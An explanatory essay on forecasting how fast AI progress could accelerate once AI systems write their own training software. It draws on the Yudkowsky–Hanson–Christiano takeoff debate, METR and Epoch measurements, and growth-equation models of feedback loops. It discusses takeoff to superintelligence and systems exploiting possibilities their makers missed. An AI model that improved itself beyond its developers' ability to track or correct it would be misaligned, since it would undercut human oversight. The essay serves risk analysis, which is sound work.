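# Forecasting how fast a self-improving AI speeds up, and why its developers may not know

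## The quantity to be forecast

AI companies now use their own AI systems to build the next ones. The systems write code, monitor training runs and test changes to the methods that produced them. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. As early as 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design machines better than itself, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

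People now use Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" in two senses. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to mean a burst of AI-driven progress that produces years of advances in months or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and they point out that Good's conclusion fails if new ideas become hard enough to find. Under either sense, the practical dispute is about the speed-up, which is how many times faster overall AI progress is than it was during some stated earlier period.

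### Computing power and software

Developers can improve AI by using more computing power, which means more chips, better chips or longer training runs. They can also improve the software, which Chan and colleagues define broadly to include data, algorithms, code and the way a company organises its research. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, but new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Most worry about a sudden speed-up therefore concerns software.

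Software efficiency, written A, is how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of capability. Suppose a developer needs 900 units of computing power to train a model that passes a fixed set of tests. A year later, with better methods, 300 units are enough, and a year after that, 100. A has gone from 1 to 3 to 9 on the same chips. A developer who still has 900 units after the first year can train a model that would have needed 2,700 units a year earlier.

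A tripling each year is a realistic figure, which Cunningham and colleagues take from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and co-authors. They also note that the computing power needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 on a basic measure of text prediction fell 700-fold by 2026, which is about 2.5-fold a year.

A can't be measured directly, so researchers usually estimate how much of a capability gain the extra computing power explains and credit the rest to software. That remainder depends on scale, since some methods help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite one analysis that put software progress at 1.5 times a year for small runs and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. Software progress can also make training cheaper, which gives a more capable system for the same money, or make running cheaper, which gives more copies of the same system. Chan and colleagues say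 it is unclear how a single A should weigh the two.

### Level, rate, acceleration and uplift

Much confusion about AI progress comes from failing to distinguish four quantities. In an example that separates them, a hypothetical company's best model starts Year 1 with 100 points on some capability scale.

| Year | Level at year's end | Rate (points gained in the year) | Acceleration (change in the rate) | Speed-up over Year 1 | Uplift to one researcher |
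|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 120 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 132 | 12 | +2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 147 | 15 | +3 | 1.5 | 2 |

A rival that gains 10 points every year and finishes Year 4 at 160 points has the better model but has not sped up. So a startling new model by itself is evidence of the level of capability, but only weak evidence of the rate of progress.

Uplift is how much more one person or team gets done with AI than without it. Say the researcher in the table writes code four times as fast in Year 4. If coding used to fill two-thirds of her week, and the rest of her work, reading results and choosing what to try next, takes as long as before, she does her whole job twice as fast. The company gains less than she does, because her extra experiments wait for the same chips as everyone else's and some repeat a colleague's work.

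Real figures show the same gap. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, claimed that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the non-profit AI evaluator METR, used economic models to estimate from that claim a researcher uplift of more than 2 times, though he warns that some of his colleagues disagree. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff, in informal polls, put their own gain from the newest model as high as 12 times, while METR put the company's speed-up near 2.

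Acceleration means that the growth rate itself rises, as when A triples one year and quadruples the next. Exponential growth can be mistaken for acceleration because its yearly gains keep getting larger. If A triples every year, going 1, 3, 9, 27, each gain is three times the last, but the growth rate is constant. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when it continues with no growth in people, chips or other outside inputs.

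### Two yardsticks

Showing that progress has doubled in speed requires a lasting scale for measuring capability. Single benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers) don't provide one. Models reach the top marks within one to three years, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, and after that their scores no longer show which model is more capable.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch works out which benchmarks are harder by comparing the results of models tested on several of them, and a model scores higher by doing well on the hard ones. Cunningham and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.8 one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. The index's weakness is that an ECI value is, in Epoch's words, "an abstract number". A statistical model sets the size of a point,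 so twice as many points in a year means twice the progress only if equal gaps in points reflect equal gaps in capability.

The other measure is METR's time horizon. METR times people on a large set of tasks, then gives AI systems the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model runs, so a model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes. Progress on this measure is steady when the horizon's doubling time stays constant and accelerates when it shrinks. Chan and colleagues read METR's data as showing a doubling roughly every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024.

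Time horizons have their own weakness because METR could build the scale only from tasks with a checkable result. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in a November 2026 update from METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. The new suite includes longer and more open-ended work. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

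Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a harsher criticism, that the horizons of AI systems on real research work are far shorter than METR's chart and its extrapolations suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives this argument some support. It estimates that in October the company's agents (AI systems that carry out a task in many steps without supervision) succeeded on only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Both measures are better for showing that the pace has changed than for determining by how much.

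Epoch used both to test for acceleration since 2023 and found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures. The best fit was two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning line starts with a one-off jump in level, then climbs at two to three times the rate of the other line.

### The threshold and the loop

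The forecast starts from a capability threshold, the point at which an AI system writes software for a given function better than the best human teams. The function is the software's job, such as compressing video or routing deliveries. To test whether a system has reached the threshold, one would give it and a world-class team the same specification and compare the results on speed, cost and errors.

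The words "for a given function" matter because AI ability is uneven. Inside OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar split in company documents, with models generally beating people who get 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem but doing badly at complex debugging. A system could therefore pass the threshold for one kind of software years before it does for another.

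For most functions, crossing the threshold does not make the AI itself more capable. An AI that writes better video compression software makes files smaller, but its own abilities stay the same. AI training software is different because it is the code and methods that turn data and computing power into a model. Improving it means getting more capability from the same computing power, or the same capability from less, which is an increase in software efficiency. A system that crosses the threshold for training software therefore produces a successor that is better placed to improve that software again.

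The AI system improves the training software, which lets the company train a more capable successor or run more copies of the current system on the same chips. This larger or more capable AI workforce does more research each month, and some of that research improves the training software again. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Each round of improvement gets shorter if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and longer if it grows more slowly. Economists write this balance as a growth equation.

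Chan and colleagues list other factors that slow progress: experiments need chips, training needs data, some tasks are hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more no matter how good the researchers are.

Older technologies have loops like this too, since better chips run better chip-design tools. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may differ in how much it contributes to making its own successor. The loop doesn't need an AI that is good at everything. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy, and show that the narrow ones could accelerate alone. An AI company's research might then speed up sharply while its customers noticed little change.

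### Partial and full automation

Writing the best training software is a large part of AI research, but the work also includes choosing questions, dividing up the chips and deciding which results to believe. People still do some of these other tasks under partial automation and none under full automation. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) treats full automation as a separate threshold, reached when AI handles the entire cycle from framing research questions to refining the next system. An AI could write better training code than any team and still fall short of that threshold.

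Human labor limits the speedup until AI does all of the work. If AI does 90% of the work on every project instantly and for free, the same staff, spending all their time on the remaining 10%, can finish at most ten times as many projects. If AI does 99%, they can finish at most a hundred times as many. At 100%, human labor no longer limits the number of projects, but chips, data, time and the difficulty of the problems still do.

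Chan and colleagues estimate how large the workforce could then be. By their estimate, OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used around 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could supply some 20 million researcher-days of work every day, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's models do. It also counts only workers and doesn't account for the experiments they would be waiting to run.

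AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. METR (2026), in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, faulted the company for overlooking this possibility. Companies can also use AI for less research than it is able to do. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company might keep human researchers after AI could match them at equal cost, because of regulation or slowness to change.

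### The question

Suppose that on some date a company has a system that writes AI training software better than the best human teams. How many times faster will AI progress be over the following months than it was over a stated earlier period, and how wide should the forecaster's range be?

A forecast has to state the earlier period that the speed-up is measured against, because the choice changes the answer. METR compared Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. It cautioned, as Infobae reports, that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later speed-up look larger. The forecast also has to state how long the speed-up lasts, since a fivefold speed-up could last six weeks or two years. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until the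 parts it can't improve limit overall progress.

A year of progress takes eight months with a speed-up of 1.5, four months with a speed-up of 3, and about five weeks with a speed-up of 10. A forecaster who can't rule out any of the three can't tell a safety team how much time it has before that progress arrives.

Even people with access to Anthropic's records find the present value hard to pin down. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the non-public evidence its evaluators saw could plausibly be read in several ways, and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure of it too. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but added that "it's hard to say exactly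 how much".

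## The argument that the speed-up cannot be known in advance

Better records might tell Anthropic how much AI speeds up its research today. They may still not tell it, or any other developer, how large the speed-up will be after the threshold. The argument for that conclusion has five steps:

1. An AI system past the threshold for AI training software can work on the software that produced it.
2. Its output then becomes its input, because each improvement makes the AI researchers of the next round more capable or more numerous.
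3. The speed of this loop depends on the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. People have observed those returns only with human researchers in charge of the work.
4. Small differences in the returns compound over many rounds into very different paths.
5. So no record from before the threshold fixes the rate after it, for the developer or for anyone else.

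### Machines that design better machines

The oldest part of the argument is the loop in which machines design better machines. David Chalmers's *The Singularity* credits it to I. J. Good's 1965 article. Good began with an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. His conclusion about an explosion rests on the fact that designing machines is one of those activities. He also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*), but no one did.

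Good's reasoning implies that machines would keep improving, but not how fast. Suppose each machine designs a better one, with each gain half as large as the last: 10 points, then 5, then 2.5. Every machine improves on its designer, as Good required, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. To get an explosion, Good needed a further assumption about how much better each new design would be.

### Returns on reinvestment

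In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) treated that assumption as the question to investigate. He quotes Chalmers's name for it, the "proportionality thesis", which says that a system that is more intelligent by some amount can design systems that are more intelligent by the same amount. An AI can put its work into getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. Each of these lets it do more or better work, which it can invest again. Yudkowsky calls the gains from this process "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and it is unknown how large they are in each round.

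He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. The growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. Had k been 1.0006 for the other, prompt neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

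Fermi had calculated which layer of uranium would make the pile self-sustaining, and he controlled the pile with a neutron-absorbing rod that he had his team pull out in steps. After each pull, the output rose and then levelled off. Before the last pull, he announced that this time the output would keep climbing, and it did. Someone with only the graph of past output would have expected it to level off again. Fermi knew better because he understood uranium atoms, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody understands how intelligence works nearly that well. He adds that he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent.

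If the equivalent of k for AI is below 1, he expects an "intelligence fizzle". Many computing problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so an AI that puts w units of work into itself might gain only log(w). With 1,000 units the gain is about 6.908, and reinvesting it raises the total only to about 6.915. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the world's growth rate. If k is far above 1 and reinvestment is quick, an AI improves vastly before anyone can build a new chip factory.

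### Why the historical evidence doesn't settle it

Yudkowsky looked for observations that would tell these cases apart and found many, but they pointed in different directions. In computer chess, each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of rating points, which looks like a fizzle. Better software added far more. Deep Blue, the machine that played Garry Kasparov, had a rating of around 2,700 at 11.8 billion operations a second. Deep Rybka 3, a later program, had a rating of 3,202 at 2.4 billion, about 500 points higher with a fifth of the computing power.

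Returns on investment look better for Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, than for chess hardware. Intel's research investment grew exponentially, but the computing power of its chips doubled faster. Returns look worse for science as a whole. The number of papers published worldwide doubles about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

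He also cites the evolution of human brains, which are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. He argues that if extra thinking had brought sharply diminishing returns, brains would have shrunk to save energy as they became more efficient, but they grew instead. Evolution also did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He grants that selection for intelligence almost certainly strengthened along the way, so elapsed time is a poor measure of how much selection took place.

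He concludes that no "single Grand Growth Rule" covers all of these. In no case did the improved thing carry out the next round of improvement. People with ordinary human brains designed the chips, wrote the chess programs and did the science, and *Homo erectus* did not design its own next mutations.

That gap matters a great deal, as a version of Moore's law in which the engineers run on the chips they improve shows. Suppose computing speeds double every 18 months with human engineers. If the engineers ran on the chips, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9, then 4.5, and speeds would reach infinity after 36 months. If chips also became harder to improve exactly as fast as the engineers sped up, speeds would only quadruple in those 36 months. Both forecasts fit the same record of 18-month doublings under human engineers. Yudkowsky doesn't believe the 36-month figure, though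 he expects faster engineers to produce a faster Moore's law.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks we can still estimate the speed-up from history. He takes the "outside view", which means forecasting a case from the results of similar past cases and ignoring its details. His cases are the few past shifts to faster growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he predicted, as Yudkowsky quotes him, that the doubling time after the next shift would be a week to a month.

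Yudkowsky answers with an argument from another economist, Robert Lucas. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed stopped doing so in order to lower unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. Returns to research could shift in the same way once the researchers are AI systems. Yudkowsky also objects that everyone who takes the outside view picks a different set of cases. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extends Moore's law, while one online commenter used past predictions of a new world, none of which came true.

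Yudkowsky is more convincing on the precise rate, which the record can't fix, but the record can still rule some rates out. For instance, human evolution did not need brains a hundred times larger, which counts against any model in which each gain in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware. Yudkowsky himself calls "I don't know, so you can't know either!" a suspect argument. He would rather build models of the causes and throw out those that history contradicts, much as Fermi relied on physics and not on the graph. Step 5 is therefore sound if the record is all we have, but weaker if we also have a good theory of why research gets harder.

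### Whether skill at software is enough

Good's machine outdid people at everything, so it could do AI research. A system past a capability threshold has only beaten the best teams at one kind of software, which may not be enough to sustain self-improvement. An optimising compiler, for example, rewrites other programs so that they run faster. A programmer can run one on its own code and get a faster compiler, but the new compiler applies the same tricks, so repeating the process soon stops helping. Yudkowsky uses this as his example of self-improvement that stalls, and adds that mice would probably do no better than chance at modifying mice.

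He also thinks the loop can start with far less ability than Good required. Natural selection produced human intelligence with no foresight, so a self-improving AI might start while still worse than people at most things. His upper limit is an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann that runs faster than any person and explores many lines of work at once. If that AI couldn't design a better one, people couldn't either. His median guess falls between the compiler and that AI, and he says it is based mostly on ignorance.

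Even if a company's system writes better training code than any human team, the company can't tell from that alone whether the system will keep improving itself. The system might still be poor at choosing which experiments to run. The pace of progress would then still depend in large part on people, and the company's past record would be a better guide to its future than step 3 suggests.

### Tools that improve tools

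People have long built tools that help to make better tools, mostly without runaway results. Hanson made this point in a 2008 exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined a company called UberTool that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to improve one another until the company can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

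Hanson also gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. Engelbart led a skilled team that built them, and in 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson thought this was because a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

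Yudkowsky replied that a team's advantage depends partly on "recursivity", or how quickly it can use its output in its next round of work. He thinks this helps explain why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart's team did not. The reply has some force, because better training software changes the AI doing the research, whereas a better way to edit documents did not change the brains of Engelbart's engineers.

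Hanson's example still counts against assuming that a self-improvement loop is strong just because it exists. Engelbart understood his tools better than almost anyone and could reasonably have expected more from them than he got. The case can't show much beyond that, since it involves only one team, which ran out of money.

### Whether gradual automation would reveal the rate

If AI takes over research a piece at a time, a developer can observe the returns before the threshold, as the share of automated work rises. Hanson's view points in this direction. Yudkowsky, without Hanson's confirmation, describes him as expecting AI to enter the world economy gradually and to raise the economy's growth rate as it does more of the thinking. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) revisited and added to that case.

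Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. An AI that is mediocre at improving itself should therefore come before one that is great at it. Investors' incentives also favor building the weaker version first. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much to train one that would only transform the world. As a test, he predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

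Christiano has also made the bolder claim that when AI takes over its own improvement from people, it will continue at the pace they had just reached. If that is right, the record does determine the rate, at least at the moment of handover.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line. He agreed that some weaker system always comes first but denied that it gives useful warning. He compared this to nuclear reactors, where one with a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 0.999 is nearly identical to one with a k of 1.001 but behaves completely differently. Fermi's pile was almost critical an hour before it was critical. Yudkowsky suggested that mediocre self-improvement might precede great self-improvement by a month, or possibly by an hour. He also pointed out that, a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas handled 10% of its transactions.

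Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about how to interpret the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Chimps share most of our biology, yet they get nowhere near a tenth of the way to building a spaceship. Christiano argued that evolution did not select chimps for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every AI system useful, so AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that what evolution selected for doesn't matter. He argued that a small number of added genes made a huge range of abilities possible, so designs in which small changes have such large effects exist, and an AI project could come across one.

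Events since 2021 favour Christiano on timing. Kwa estimates that AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers substantially in the second quarter of 2026, and METR estimates that it was speeding up the whole company in October. If AI help of this kind counts as mediocre self-improvement, that stage has lasted longer than the month Yudkowsky proposed. It is harder to tell whether the returns seen during that stage will continue.

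### Returns that change with capability

A company that measures its returns while AI does half the research learns the returns only for AI systems of that ability, and the next generation's may differ. Yudkowsky expects a "bottleneck or breakthrough" pattern, in which a self-improving system either stalls without human help or passes into rapid growth, with only a narrow range of steady progress in between. If he is right, a developer could keep getting reassuring measurements until shortly before rapid growth began.

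Returns could also fall. Yudkowsky raises the possibility that an AI might reach human level through a long run of self-improvement that had used up the easy gains. Its developers would have measured high returns until then and would overestimate later returns.

Human work also makes the speed-up hard to predict. While people still do a tenth of every project, their part limits the company's output, however good its AI is at the rest. Two systems with quite different abilities could therefore produce similar speed-ups until they take over the last tenth.

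Measurements from partial automation still give a forecaster some evidence. Most of the historical processes that Yudkowsky lists behaved regularly over time, and he takes this as a sign that they had lasting causes. If returns stayed the same while AI's share of research rose from 30% to 60% to 90%, that would be decent evidence about the first months after full automation, but poor evidence about systems several generations later, because they would be further from anything that people had measured.

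### Hard to forecast is not the same as fast

None of the five steps implies that the returns are large. A system could pass the threshold, improve its own training software, use its output as input, and then run out of easy improvements within weeks. The whole argument would be true of that system, yet its developer would have seen a speed-up barely above 1. Anyone who uses the argument to say that a tenfold speed-up is possible must accept that a speed-up of 1.2 is possible too.

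Yudkowsky does expect an explosion, but for different reasons. He believes that history contradicts most of the regular growth curves that would not produce one, and he thinks human minds fall far short of the best possible design. He notes, for example, that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He is much less sure about the pace. He writes that getting from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence might take months or years, or days or seconds. A reader can agree with him about that uncertainty and still reject his reasons for expecting an explosion.

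One of Yudkowsky's points does push the range upwards. A system cleverer than its makers would look for possibilities they had missed and use only the good ones, so surprises should help it more often than they hurt it. He leaves this argument out of his main case because he worries that nothing could count against it. The argument also applies mainly to systems already well beyond people, so it has little bearing on the first months after a system passes the threshold for training software.

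Progress can be predictable and still be fast. The Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down. The post describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. A developer in that scenario could see each step coming and still have very little time to prepare.

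Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

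## What growth models say about the speed after the threshold

Yudkowsky asked how much an AI gets back from each round of work that it invests in itself. Economists have an equation for the same question about ordinary research. Charles Jones published the original in 1995 as a model of how new ideas drive growth, and Chan and colleagues write it for AI software as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast software efficiency, A, is rising at a given moment. E is research effort, which for now means the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make improvements twice as fast. If λ is 0.8, they make them only 1.74 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements are to find as A rises.

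Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the rise in A as a proportion of its current level:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate unless the company adds researchers, so steady progress requires a growing research staff. Cunningham and colleagues note that economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, is the returns to research. With λ at 0.8 and β at 1, a company that doubles its research effort every year will settle at a rate of 0.8 doublings of A per year.

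### When AI does all the research

After full automation, with a fixed stock of chips, E depends on the software. If software gains reduce the compute needed to run AI, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If the gains reduce the compute needed for training, Chan and colleagues assume that the resulting, more capable system is worth proportionally more researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

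In both cases E is a constant multiplied by A, so A can replace E in the equation:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and every gain in A raises the growth rate. If they are equal, r is 1 and A grows exponentially at a constant rate. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls as A rises.

Suppose three companies start with the same growth rate, g, and all have a β of 1, so r equals λ. Ten doublings multiply A by 1,024.

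| r | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for the first doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | g/4 | 0.74/g | 15/g |
| 1.0 | g | 0.69/g | 6.9/g |
| 1.2 | 4g | 0.65/g | 3.75/g |

Over the ten doublings of A, the growth rate changes by a factor of 1,024^(λ−β), which is 1,024^0.2, or 4, when r is 1.2. The total time is the sum of the times for each small gain in A at the growth rate at that point. In units of 1/g, that sum is (4 − 1) ÷ 0.2, or 15, for r = 0.8, the natural logarithm of 1,024, about 6.9, for r = 1, and (1 − 1/4) ÷ 0.2, or 3.75, for r = 1.2. If A triples in a year at the starting rate, g is about 1.1 per year, and the ten doublings take 13.7 years for r = 0.8, 6.3 years for r = 1 and 3.4 years for r = 1.2.

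When r is 1.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to a finite total, so A goes to infinity at time 5/g. This vertical asymptote is what "intelligence explosion" means in the strict sense. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, but A never stops growing.

### What the equation means for a forecast

The three companies are hard to tell apart early on. If A starts out tripling each year, their first doublings take 8.1, 7.6 and 7.1 months. To know which path it was on, a developer would have to detect differences of about two weeks in the doubling time of a quantity it can only infer. Past data don't help much, because two of the three estimates of r that Chan and colleagues cite have ranges that include 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2.

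r alone does not determine the speed, because it is the ratio of λ to β, while the growth rate depends on their difference. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2, and ten doublings only double the growth rate and take 5/g, where g is the initial growth rate. If λ is 2.4 and β is 2, r is still 1.2, but ten doublings raise the growth rate sixteenfold and take 2.3/g.

The starting growth rate also matters, and full automation could change it abruptly. Suppose a company's effective research staff grows tenfold on the day AI takes over, and chips don't limit research. With λ at 0.8, the growth rate jumps 6.3-fold. If β is 1, r is 0.8 and the growth rate then falls, but it doesn't return to its old level until A has grown 10,000-fold. If A was tripling every year before automation, that growth takes about 3.8 years, compared with 8.4 years at the old pace. So progress could average more than twice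 its old speed for nearly four years, even in a company whose returns are too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

Chan and colleagues put estimates of λ and β from past software progress into the equation and calculated that the growth rate would rise tenfold in about 17 months if the returns stayed the same and no other bottleneck appeared. They warn that economists have checked the equation against growth of a few per cent a year, and that an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range. They also point out that the equation gives infinite progress with infinite labor, which is impossible because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and chips have a maximum speed.

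### Loops with several links

The step from A to E combines more than one link, since better software has to produce a better AI before that AI can do better research. Cunningham and colleagues model these links separately and measure the strength of each by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent. They multiply the elasticities along a loop to get the loop's strength.

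Suppose that 1% more software efficiency (A) raises AI capability by 0.5%, and that 1% more capability raises the pace of discovery (dA/dt) by 1.6%. The loop from software to capability and back, which Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop, then has a strength of 0.5 × 1.6, or 0.8. Software efficiency also affects discovery directly, because past improvements can make the next ones harder or easier to find. In Jones's equation the strength of this direct effect is 1 − β, which is zero when β is 1.

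Separate loops add together, so their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

direct effect + core feedback loop > 1

The total has to exceed 1 because the growth rate rises only if a 1% rise in A speeds up discovery by more than 1%. In the example the total is 0.8 and progress fades, as it does for the company with r = 0.8.

The same condition can be rewritten as a product of three numbers: r, how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and how strongly capability responds to software efficiency. Chan and colleagues in effect set the product of the last two to 1 when they made E proportional to A. If more capable systems contribute more to research than that assumes, the product could be 1.5, and an r of 0.8 would then give a total of 1.2 and an accelerating loop. Chan and colleagues suggest the product might be above 1 because a huge number of mediocre researchers may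 be unable to replace one genius.

The strength of the loop does not depend on the scale used for capability, which is useful because capability has no agreed unit. On a different scale, 1% more efficiency might raise capability by 1% and 1% more capability might raise discovery by 0.8%, but the strength would still be 0.8.

If people still do some of the research, or if chips for experiments run short, a more capable AI adds less and less to the pace of discovery, and the whole loop weakens. The condition therefore applies only to the moment when someone measures the elasticities. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that today's loops are below the threshold but strengthening.

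A second software loop comes from improvements that make AI systems cheaper to run. A company can then run more of them, and those systems look for improvements in training as well. This loop can push a company past the threshold when the core loop alone falls short. Suppose the core loop has a strength of 0.8 and one pass through the running-cost loop adds 0.15. If cheaper running also helps to find further ways to cut running costs, with a strength of 0.4, the 0.15 grows to 0.15 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 0.25, and the total is 1.05, just above the threshold of 1. In a test by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model but soon ran out of improvements to find, which suggests that the real loop is weak at present.

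### When only narrow capabilities accelerate

The core loop runs on the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, so the condition for accelerating software efficiency does not include broad capability. Broad capability also accelerates only if enough of the software gains pass through to it. Cunningham and colleagues add a term for how that pass-through changes as A rises. Suppose the loops have a total strength of 1.2 and the pass-through shrinks by 0.3% for each 1% rise in A. Subtracting 0.3 from 1.2 gives 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1, so growth in broad capability slows even though software efficiency accelerates. After ten doublings of A, software efficiency is growing four times as fast as at the start, but the pass-through has fallen to an eighth of its starting value, so broad capability is growing at half its original rate.

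The pass-through might shrink because practical work needs data that better algorithms can't supply. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so AI might overtake people at improving algorithms while remaining worse at most other things. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration sooner than a broad one, mostly in areas where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and software.

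They admit that a clean split between narrow and broad is a strong simplification. For example, a narrow system trying to raise a benchmark score might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with nearly everything.

### Growth spurts

In Cunningham and colleagues' model of growth spurts, the acceleration is temporary because training needs two processes and AI improves only one of them.

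Suppose each process uses 50 units of computing power, for a total of 100. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55 and A rises 1.8-fold. Another tenfold improvement lowers the total to 50.5 and raises A to 1.98 times its original level. Because the first process still uses 50 units, A can never quite double unless AI improves that process too.

A spurt can also end because the part being improved is close to its limit. If the routines that run calculations on the chips already work at 50% efficiency, they can improve by at most a factor of two. Other algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude, and Cunningham and colleagues see no reason to assume that all of them are near a limit. A company with many improvable parts could have one spurt after another, with pauses in between.

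They expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster. Checking new architectures, the basic designs of the networks, takes more. This is a guess from first principles, and they call for companies to document which algorithms AI research is improving the most. Without that record, a developer who measured its speed-up during the first few months might see the 1.8-fold gain and expect it to continue, when only another tenth was left.

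### The economic loop

All of these models hold chips and data fixed. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) let both grow in a theory of how advances in several research fields contribute to one another and to the economy. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues use, more capable AI raises economic output, and some of that output pays for more chips and data, which make the next AI more capable. This loop can run even without better algorithms.

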